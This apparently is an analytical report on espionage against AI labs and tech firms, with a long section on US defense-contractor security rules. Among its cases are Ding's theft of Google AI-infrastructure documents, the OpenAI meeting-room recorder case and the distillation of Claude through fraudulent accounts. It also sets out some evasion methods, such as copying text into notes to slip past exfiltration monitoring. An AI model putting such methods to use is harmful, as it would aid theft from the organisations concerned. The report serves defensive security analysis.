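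In November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges over a more aggressive approach to employees. A grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, for acting as an unregistered Russian agent, conspiracy, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. The indictment does not name the target company, but The Moscow Times (2026), in *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'*, and other outlets identify it as Palantir, whose data software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

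*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) sets out the allegations against D'iu. His handlers allegedly gave him profiles of employees, including their home addresses, relatives and supposed weaknesses. He posed as a food delivery driver to check who lived at the addresses. He photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near Palantir's Palo Alto office, and carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from employees nearby. He followed one woman for nearly 30 miles until she called 911 and found a police car. He told police he had wanted to ask her on a date.

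Prosecutors have not yet proved any of this in court. An indictment means only that a grand jury found enough evidence to bring charges. Investigators say that they found employee dossiers and $18,035 in cash at D'iu's home, and that he told them he was working for "the Motherland". The court filings do not show whether he obtained any company data. D'iu has been in custody since his first court appearance on November 2, according to *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026).

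A lab can take simple precautions before there is a verdict. Staff can use privacy screens or keep sensitive work out of cafés, and they need a number to call if someone follows them or turns up at their home. The investigation of D'iu began because the woman he had allegedly followed called the police.

### Google after Aurora

Before Aurora, Google relied on strong defenses at the edge of its network, and anyone who got past them had wide access inside. Walker (2022), the company's president of global affairs, compared this to a candy bar that was "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". In 2010 Google started a project called BeyondCorp to remove the special status of its internal network, an approach specialists call zero trust (Saltonstall, 2017, *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*).

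*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how Google controls access to its internal applications. Employees can reach them only from a computer that Google manages, which carries a digital certificate identifying it. Requests go to a gateway, which checks the certificate and sends the employee to log in with a password and a second factor. The gateway then checks whether the employee may use the application and whether the computer is in good order. A laptop that has missed recent security updates may lose some access. The gateway repeats these checks for every request, wherever the employee is. Even inside a Google building, the employee's computer connects to a network with almost no privileges.

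Google moved its staff to the new network gradually. Software on each computer recorded the connections that the new network would have blocked. If more than 99.99 percent of a computer's traffic over 30 days would have passed, Google could begin blocking the rest as a trial. After another successful 30 days, it moved the computer to the new network. Employees whose tools were not ready could get temporary exemptions. Ward and Beyer reported in 2014 that most kinds of work could already run on the new system, but they expected a few old programs to take much longer. A lab that starts early, while it has fewer old programs, should find the change easier.

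Under these rules, an intruder who takes over a sales employee's laptop can reach only what that employee can use. But an intruder who takes over the laptop of a developer who works on the login system may reach its code. The checks also cannot stop employees from misusing access they need for their jobs.

Google also gave its staff security keys, small devices they plug in to log in. A security key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything an attacker could reuse. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. Google cites a year-long study with two universities, published in 2019, in which none of the users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. By comparison, codes sent by text message blocked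 66 percent of targeted attacks.

This is good evidence that security keys stop phishing, which hackers use to steal passwords, but much weaker evidence about BeyondCorp as a whole. The figure for employees comes from Google and leaves out any account takeovers that Google missed.

The 2023 theft from Microsoft offers a rough comparison. Google's analysts linked Storm-0558, which carried out the theft, to the group behind both Aurora and the 2011 theft from RSA. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to protect their login systems against such attacks, while Microsoft had not done enough. The Board judged that each practice it recommended for login systems would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. But this is one case, and the Board learned about the other providers partly from their own briefings. A successful theft from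 one of them could also have gone unnoticed.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft's first repairs in 2023 were to cancel the stolen key, fix the flaw that had let a consumer key open business accounts, and replace other signing keys. Almost immediately, Storm-0558 turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that the forged tokens no longer worked. The repairs did not address the old test account that the SVR used later that year.

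The Secure Future Initiative is meant to fix such weaknesses across the company. By April 2025, Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the initiative, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). Among other changes, Microsoft moved the system that signs consumer tokens onto confidential computing hardware, which keeps data encrypted in memory, making keys harder to copy.

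Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a commentary on the technology site Thurrott, rejected that description because Microsoft had kept developing its main products, whereas it had halted their development for an earlier security campaign in the 2000s. The Cyber Safety Review Board had urged Microsoft to consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

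The number of engineers shows how much work Microsoft has done, but not whether a state would now find it harder to break in. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that attackers respond to each improvement by looking for another way in. Better evidence would come from outside specialists trying to repeat the intrusions of 2023 and 2024, or from a second official review. The Board's previous members will not conduct that review, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025.

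## What is known about spying on AI labs

Much less is publicly known about spying on AI labs than about spying on defense contractors or technology firms. The public record contains one conviction, one pending prosecution and several claims that no court has examined. The table grades each claim by its strongest public support. "Officially asserted" means a government agency or the company concerned has made the claim, but it has not been tested in court. "Reported" means the claim comes from journalists or security researchers.

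| Target | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding stole trade secrets about AI supercomputers | Proved in court, under appeal |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government | Charged, but a judge found too little evidence |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Abdulrahman Alfozan hid a recorder in an executive meeting room | Charged |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The Saudi government was connected with the recorder | Suspected |
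| OpenAI, 2024 | A group probably based in China sent phishing emails to staff | Officially asserted, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | People applied for jobs under false identities | Officially asserted, by Anthropic |
| US labs | Six companies copied models by distillation | Officially asserted, by three US agencies |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An intruder took details from an internal research forum | Reported |
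| Anthropic, 2026 | Phishing messages impersonated an employee | Reported |
| Any lab | A state stole the weights of a closed frontier model | Suspected at most |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying its confidential documents in 2022. He pasted their contents into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Software that monitors a network for outgoing confidential files may not recognize the same text in a new document.

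The Google engineer uploaded more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned this infrastructure, not the weights of any model. A company with the documents would still have had to build the machines, but prosecutors argued that it could have skipped much of the design work.

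While at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology. While he was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices. Google learned that he had presented his startup to investors in China and locked him out of its network in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads.

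Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets because Google had not taken the reasonable measures the law requires to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labeled its confidential material incoherently. The jury rejected the argument. Still, a lab that lets everyone read its research makes theft easier and may make a thief harder to convict.

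On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to prove the government was involved in the theft. They relied heavily on Ding's late 2023 application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China catch up in computing power.

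But Ding had already uploaded the files by late 2023. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding had meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded them, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. In June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding wanted to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

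On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The trial had produced no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that he planned to give the secrets to an official. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he hoped, in the judge's words, to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

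On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) put it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

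On October 19 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had given Zhisuan seed funding for a stake. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, so the sanctions did not require the proof of intent that was missing at trial. Beijing strongly objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

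Ding's case is good evidence that an insider can take a lab's infrastructure secrets, but not that China sent someone to do it. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later the judge found that the evidence could not support that claim, so official statements about other cases deserve some caution until a court has tested them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the theft went unnoticed for more than a year at a company with far stronger security than most.

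### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room at the company's San Francisco offices. He has pleaded not guilty.

OpenAI staff found the recorder on about September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it or attend meetings there.

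Prosecutors say that on October 5 Alfozan went into the room and looked behind the television. The same day, he left a bag in another room, where security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the prosecutors' announcement. FBI agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

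OpenAI appears to have handled this stage well. It called in the FBI and did not fire Alfozan until the day of his arrest. Twitter had confronted its own suspected Saudi agent, Ali Alzabarah, before he could be arrested, and he got away.

Prosecutors allege that before the recorder appeared, Alfozan repeatedly inquired through a workplace tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. They also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that would start when someone spoke, allow live listening and encrypt its memory card. A lab could detect an unusual series of searches about executives' rooms, much as it could detect a request for a complete file list. The chatbot queries would be harder to spot because they came from an account outside the company.

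The allegations about Alfozan's Saudi contacts come mainly from a detention memo in which prosecutors argued that he might flee. He had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new AI initiative in the kingdom and wanted him to join it. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. A note called "Riyadh tasks" listed finding an apartment, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

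After the arrest, Alfozan's wife and son left the United States on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked. The defense says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of her visa. It also says she plans to return, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bond, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said the offer resembled a "blank check".

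These contacts could mean that Alfozan was gathering information for people in Saudi Arabia, or that he was planning to move home with his family and take a job there. Neither a job offer from a royal nor a consulate's help for a citizen in jail shows that anyone asked him to record a meeting.

Judge Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, but on November 24 agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan must pay $500,000 of the bond, and three longtime friends guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

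Alfozan's lawyers said in their request for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They had earlier said he might face "additional serious charges".

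More allegations against Alfozan have emerged, but prosecutors have not expanded the charge. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported that prosecutors also accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading files to Dropbox. The Indian newspaper Jagran reported an accusation that he secretly recorded dozens of meetings. The recorder had been behind the television for only about two days, so that number presumably includes other recordings.

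By the end of November, prosecutors had still charged him with only one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial begins on January 20, 2027, before Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the weights, but the statement did not cover what people said in the meeting room. Executives discussing which research had worked might reveal an algorithmic insight in a sentence or two. Microsoft's first statement about the 2023 Russian intrusion was also reassuring, but what it found after investigating further was less so.

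### Intruders, phishing and false applicants

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that nothing belonging to customers or partners had been taken, and believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

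If that belief was right, someone without a state's resources obtained part of what a state would want. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it was, because OpenAI did not publish its evidence or involve the agency best placed to recognize a foreign intelligence service. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, warned the board afterward that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security.

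An internal forum is hard to protect because it is only useful if many researchers can read it. An intruder with one employee's account may be able to read years of discussion about which experiments failed, which published papers rarely cover. But an intruder working through old messages will usually open far more of them than an employee looking for an answer, and a lab can set an alert for that.

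In October 2024, OpenAI announced that a group it called SweetSpecter, probably based in China, had sent phishing emails to employees' work and personal addresses that year. The senders posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attached a file that would have installed spying software. OpenAI said that its filters had kept the messages out of work inboxes, and that it had learned of the campaign from an outside source. It could not filter personal accounts in the same way, so it depended on employees to recognize the messages there.

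In 2026, attackers impersonated an Anthropic employee in phishing messages. Impersonation like this doesn't require breaking into anything, and the people most likely to answer already deal with the lab, such as suppliers, outside researchers and officials. Recipients can check an unexpected request by contacting the employee through an address or number they already have.

Anthropic has also told investors, in its securities filing, about job applicants who used false identities. An impostor who is hired gets a laptop, a password and a reason to ask questions, and so doesn't need malicious software. The method is common elsewhere. US prosecutors have brought several cases over North Koreans who used stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at American companies, mostly to earn money for their government.

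Even a security company can miss such an applicant. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognize phishing, announced in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. It caught him because he began loading malicious software as soon as his work computer arrived, which a patient spy would have put off while he did the job he was hired for.

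An applicant's false identity does not show who sent them. Some impostors want a salary and others want access, and a lab that rejects one at the interview may never find out which. Reports of rejected impostors are evidence of attempts, but they can't show how many others were hired.

### Distillation

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation that named six companies. The White House had already accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as noted in The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

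In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

According to the accusers, the companies got access to Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. The companies allegedly focused on valuable abilities such as programming and using software tools, and sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is useful for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its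 traffic to it within a day.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic said it identified the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment details and patterns of questions across accounts, and with help from other companies that had seen the same activity.

An official advisory carries more weight than a lab's complaint, because the agencies can use intelligence that no lab has. But neither has been tested in court, and the labs have a commercial interest in describing their competitors' progress as copying. Large numbers of questions to a model can also come from legitimate testing or from a product built on it. The strongest public evidence would be account records that an independent examiner could trace to a company's staff.

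Even if every allegation is correct, distillation should be counted as an attempt to obtain a lab's technology, but not as a break-in. It affects how much a thief would gain by also stealing the weights.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no lab, court or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a closed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than a hundred experts, found no confirmed case as of December 2025. In the cases made public since then, Ding took documents about infrastructure, and OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan took weights.

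Weights have also leaked in less serious cases, where no state was involved and the company had already given copies to outsiders. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak within days.

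These leaks became public quickly because the people responsible wanted others to have the files. Criminals who stole a lab's best model would also have reason to reveal the theft, in order to demand a ransom or sell the model. An intelligence service would do neither, and could run the model on its own computers for years. The lab might not notice, because it would still have its original.

The lack of public cases is therefore much stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Suppose the initial estimate of the chance of a theft is 50 percent for each group. If nine in ten thefts by criminals became public, finding no public case would lower the estimate for criminals to about 9 percent. If only one in ten thefts by states became public, the estimate for states would fall only to about 47 percent. These rates are invented, although the Senate's 2014 inquiry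 found that US Transportation Command knew about only one in ten serious intrusions into its contractors.

A lab would have to notice a theft before it could confirm one, and the contractor cases suggest that victims often learn of a theft only months later, from the FBI. The lab would then have to decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI kept quiet about the forum intrusion for more than a year. A government that learned of a theft through its own spying might also keep it secret to protect the source.

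The companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its answers. This is weak evidence that they did not have stolen weights, because a company with Claude's weights could have generated the answers on its own machines. But an intelligence service could still have had the weights and chosen not to share them with commercial firms.

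## The security rules for defense contractors and what they achieved

The US government has two sets of security rules for defense contractors. A company that handles classified information needs official approval before it gets access, and government inspectors check on it afterward. A company that handles only controlled unclassified information, which includes much of the technical data on weapons, has mostly assessed its own security.

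### Classified work

The National Industrial Security Program dates from 1993, when President George H. W. Bush ordered agencies to replace their separate rules for contractors with a single set. DCSA, the agency that collects contractors' reports of suspicious contacts, runs the program for the Pentagon and more than 30 other agencies.

A company can join only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for a contract that requires access to secrets. DCSA then examines the company, and its top executive, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat program must each obtain a personal clearance. If the company meets these requirements, it receives a facility clearance, which means the government trusts it with secrets up to a certain level. It needs further approval to store them on its own premises.

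The company also has to disclose its foreign owners, lenders, directors and income. If a foreign interest could influence the company, DCSA will insist on limits. For a small foreign stake, a board resolution that bars the investor from classified matters may be enough. A company under foreign control may need a proxy agreement, under which cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares and run the business with little input from the owner.

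Employees who need access to classified information apply for their own clearance, at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level, and normally only US citizens qualify. They answer detailed questions about their foreign contacts, debts and criminal record, and investigators check the answers. The government used to repeat the investigation every few years, but now relies largely on continuous automated checks. Cleared employees may see only the information their particular job requires.

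The most sensitive intelligence must stay in a SCIF, a room or building with alarms, controlled doors, and walls that resist intruders and block sound. Visitors leave their phones outside. A contractor's classified computers need DCSA's authorization and have no connection to the internet.

Since 2016, cleared contractors have also had to run an insider-threat program. A senior official combines warning signs from the personnel, security and IT departments, and the company trains employees and monitors activity on classified systems. The government had tightened its own rules in 2011, after the soldier Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network.

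### Controlled unclassified information

Unclassified networks had no comparable rules until November 2013, when the Pentagon began adding a security clause to its contracts. The clause required contractors to protect certain technical information with 51 measures and to report intrusions to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them. In 2015 the Pentagon replaced the 51 measures with a new standard, NIST SP 800-171, and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet it.

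The standard, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains 110 requirements. For example, contractors must limit each user's access, keep logs, control portable drives, fix known flaws and encrypt sensitive data. They must also require a second login step for remote access. QinetiQ did not require one in 2010, which let hackers log in with a stolen password.

A contractor could comply on paper before it met all 110 requirements if it wrote a plan to fix the gaps. For years the Pentagon did not routinely collect evidence of how many gaps remained. From late 2020, contractors had to post a score in a Pentagon database. They started from 110 and subtracted one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, so the lowest possible score was −203. In most cases nobody outside the company checked the score.

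### CMMC and its suspension

CMMC was meant to supply the missing checks. The Pentagon created it in 2020 after its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Contractors complained that the first version was too complex and expensive, and the Pentagon completed a simpler version with three levels in October 2024.

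| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpublished contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for defense-related information, an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

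Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Private assessors examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the protections, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases. Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts on November 10, 2025. Assessments by private organizations would follow in November 2026, Level 3 assessments in November 2027, and the full program in November 2028.

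On July 13, 2026, four months before private assessments were due to begin, the Pentagon suspended all phases of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program after the first. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argued that the costs were driving small companies away and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Lopez, 2026). The Small Business Administration had estimated that one certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800 (SBA, 2026). Davies also wrote in a memorandum that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026).

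Under the suspension, officials also had to remove any requirement for a private or Pentagon assessment from existing contracts, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains. The 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the 72-hour reporting rule remain in force, and the Pentagon still checks selected contractors itself. Companies can still seek certification voluntarily.

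A Pentagon task force then asked the industry for advice. It received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described the steps the task force was considering. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security vendor Hive Systems, these included clearer labeling of sensitive information, a newer version of the NIST standard and a narrower restart of private assessments. The Pentagon had approved none of them by the end of October, so contractors were still mostly assessing their own compliance.

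### How well contractors complied

In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and, according to CSIS, found that all ten violated the NIST standards. Ten is a small sample, and universities and other research organizations may be less strict than weapons makers. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with up to a quarter of all contractors complying. A violation can also mean failing only one of the 110 requirements. Still, the result would be unlikely if most contractors were doing what their contracts required.

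By contrast, 269 of the 277 private Level 2 assessments completed by July 2025, or 97 percent, were successful, according to ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025). But the companies had volunteered, presumably once they expected to pass, and they hired their own assessors. A 2025 Pentagon audit also found that the department had not properly checked whether assessment firms met its conditions before authorizing them, according to Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*. The 97 percent pass rate therefore shows that well-prepared companies can meet the standard, but it is weak evidence of how others would do.

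Very few companies have been through an assessment. By February 2026, 896 held a final Level 2 certificate, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. That is about 0.8 percent of the estimated 118,000 that will need one, according to a vendor announcement on Business Wire. Certification was not yet a general requirement, and the pace was ahead of the Pentagon's forecast. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC*, recorded before the pause, projected about 2,600 certificates by the end of the year, or 2.2 percent of the companies that will need one.

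There were too few assessors. The same vendor announcement reported 88 authorized assessment firms, each of which would have had to complete about 450 assessments a year to cover 118,000 companies within three years. GAO had warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage. Officials could have issued waivers, but frequent waivers would have defeated the purpose of the program.

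Legal cases show that self-reported scores can be far from the truth. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that lied to get paid, and a whistleblower who brings the case receives a share. MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. MORSE did not correct the official score until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena, and later paid $4.6 million to settle.

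Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle claims over a reported score of 98, which prosecutors said described a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The settlement did not establish liability. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* points out that in both cases the government acted on the false statements, without having to show that anyone had broken in.

Whistleblowers brought both cases, and those in the Georgia Tech case were former members of its security team. Security staff often know about weaknesses that never reach a company's official reports, so an AI lab's board should hear from them directly. The settlements do not show how common false scores are, because a case usually starts only when someone comes forward. But together with the inspector general's findings, they are good evidence that self-reporting made contractors look safer than they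 were.

### Whether thefts fell

Thefts continued after the rules took effect. The Navy contractor lost its submarine data in early 2018, weeks after the deadline for meeting the NIST standard, and RedNovember was still breaking into contractors in 2025. But nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

Counts of reported intrusions don't show much about whether the rules worked, because the rules also changed how many intrusions companies noticed and reported. Suppose contractors suffered 100 intrusions a year and reported 10 percent of them. If better security cut intrusions to 60 and better logs raised the reporting rate to 25 percent, reports would rise from 10 to 15, making security look worse.

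There is no reliable baseline either, because many intrusions went unreported before the rules, as the Senate inquiry into US Transportation Command's contractors showed. Attackers' skill and their interest in particular companies have also changed since then.

Comparing certified with uncertified companies would also be misleading, because the first companies to volunteer were probably more careful than the rest. A better test would be to pick companies at random from both groups, have the same specialists search their networks for intruders, and repeat the search over several years. This would miss the best-hidden intruders, but it would not depend on what companies chose to report.

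The Pentagon seems unsure what the rules achieved. In July 2026, after relying on self-assessments for more than eight years, it asked the industry whether they improve security in practice (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Classified and unclassified networks

Most known network thefts from contractors involved unclassified systems. The best-known losses from classified systems involved people who had permission to use them. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, for example, had both passed background investigations. Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, copied large numbers of National Security Agency files before fleeing to Hong Kong in 2013. Martin, who worked for several contractors, took classified material home for about two decades until his arrest in 2016.

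Outsiders have occasionally reached classified networks too. In 2008 an infected flash drive inserted into a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious software to classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. The Pentagon blamed a foreign intelligence service when it disclosed the incident two years later.

The pattern makes sense, because a hacker abroad cannot simply log in to a network with no outside connection. Classified systems also have fewer users, which gives hackers fewer ways in. But the public record probably exaggerates the difference. The government has strong reasons to keep breaches of classified networks secret, while a contractor's unclassified losses may come out in a lawsuit or a leak.

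Isolating systems seems to push a determined state toward recruiting an insider or bringing something into the building. Both are slower and riskier than hacking from abroad, so an AI lab would gain some protection by isolating its most valuable systems. The lab would then have to worry more about its own staff. Clearances only partly address that risk, since Dongfan Chung, the Boeing engineer who spied for China, held a Secret clearance.

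A label can also lead people to store information on the wrong kind of network, as happened with the Navy contractor's submarine files. Harper reports that contractors still complain about inconsistent labeling of controlled unclassified information, which leaves them unsure what to protect. A lab that writes its own categories can avoid some of these problems by setting a rule for collections of files as well as for individual files.

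### Weak suppliers and late rules

Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry, according to GAO. A small machine shop may hold drawings for part of a missile but employ no security specialist. The large contractors that buy from it can require better protection, and many now ask for CMMC Level 2 even from suppliers that do not handle controlled information. CSIS attributes this to the large contractors' uncertainty about what they may need to share later. The practice protects the large contractors, but it also makes small companies pay to secure information they may never receive.

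A lab can often solve the problem more cheaply by giving its suppliers less information and access. For example, a company that designs a lab's cooling system needs to know the building's heat load but doesn't need access to the network where the models run. If a supplier does need sensitive access, the lab can provide the computer and control the connection instead of relying on the supplier's security score.

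The rules also arrived late, as a comparison with the attacks shows.

| Intrusion | Rules for unclassified networks at the time |
|---|---|
| QinetiQ, 2007–2010 | No general security clause, only work with selected contractors |
| Su Bin's group, 2008–2014 | The first clause, with 51 measures, from November 2013 |
| Navy contractor, early 2018 | The 110 requirements, with almost no outside checks |
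| RedNovember, reported in 2025 | The same requirements, with self-reported scores |

NIST published a third revision of its standard in 2024, but Pentagon contracts still require the second revision, from 2020. Some delay is unavoidable when an agency has to consult an industry of about 200,000 companies and give them time to adapt. A lab doesn't have to consult anyone else, so when another company discloses a break-in, the lab can check within days whether the same method would have worked against its own systems.

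### The case for the rules

Many of the failures came from weak enforcement, and the 110 requirements are mostly sensible. CSIS argues that stolen weapons data does the same damage whether it comes from a small company or a large one, so the Pentagon has good reason to want evidence beyond a contractor's word. Much of the cost blamed on CMMC was for protections that contractors should have had since 2017. According to Hive Systems, companies responding to the Pentagon's questions often named software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and assessments as their main expenses.

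Davies's main objection is that "Compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment describes a company on one day, and its network may be different a month later. She also told the conference that CMMC does not cover the computers that run factory equipment. Both criticisms are fair, but they are reasons for more frequent and broader checks. Most contractors will have no outside check during the suspension, and George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) notes that the threat continues.

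The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations while keeping outside verification. It has an interest in keeping assessments, but the record supports outside verification. Companies graded themselves for years, and outside reviewers often found the grades too high.

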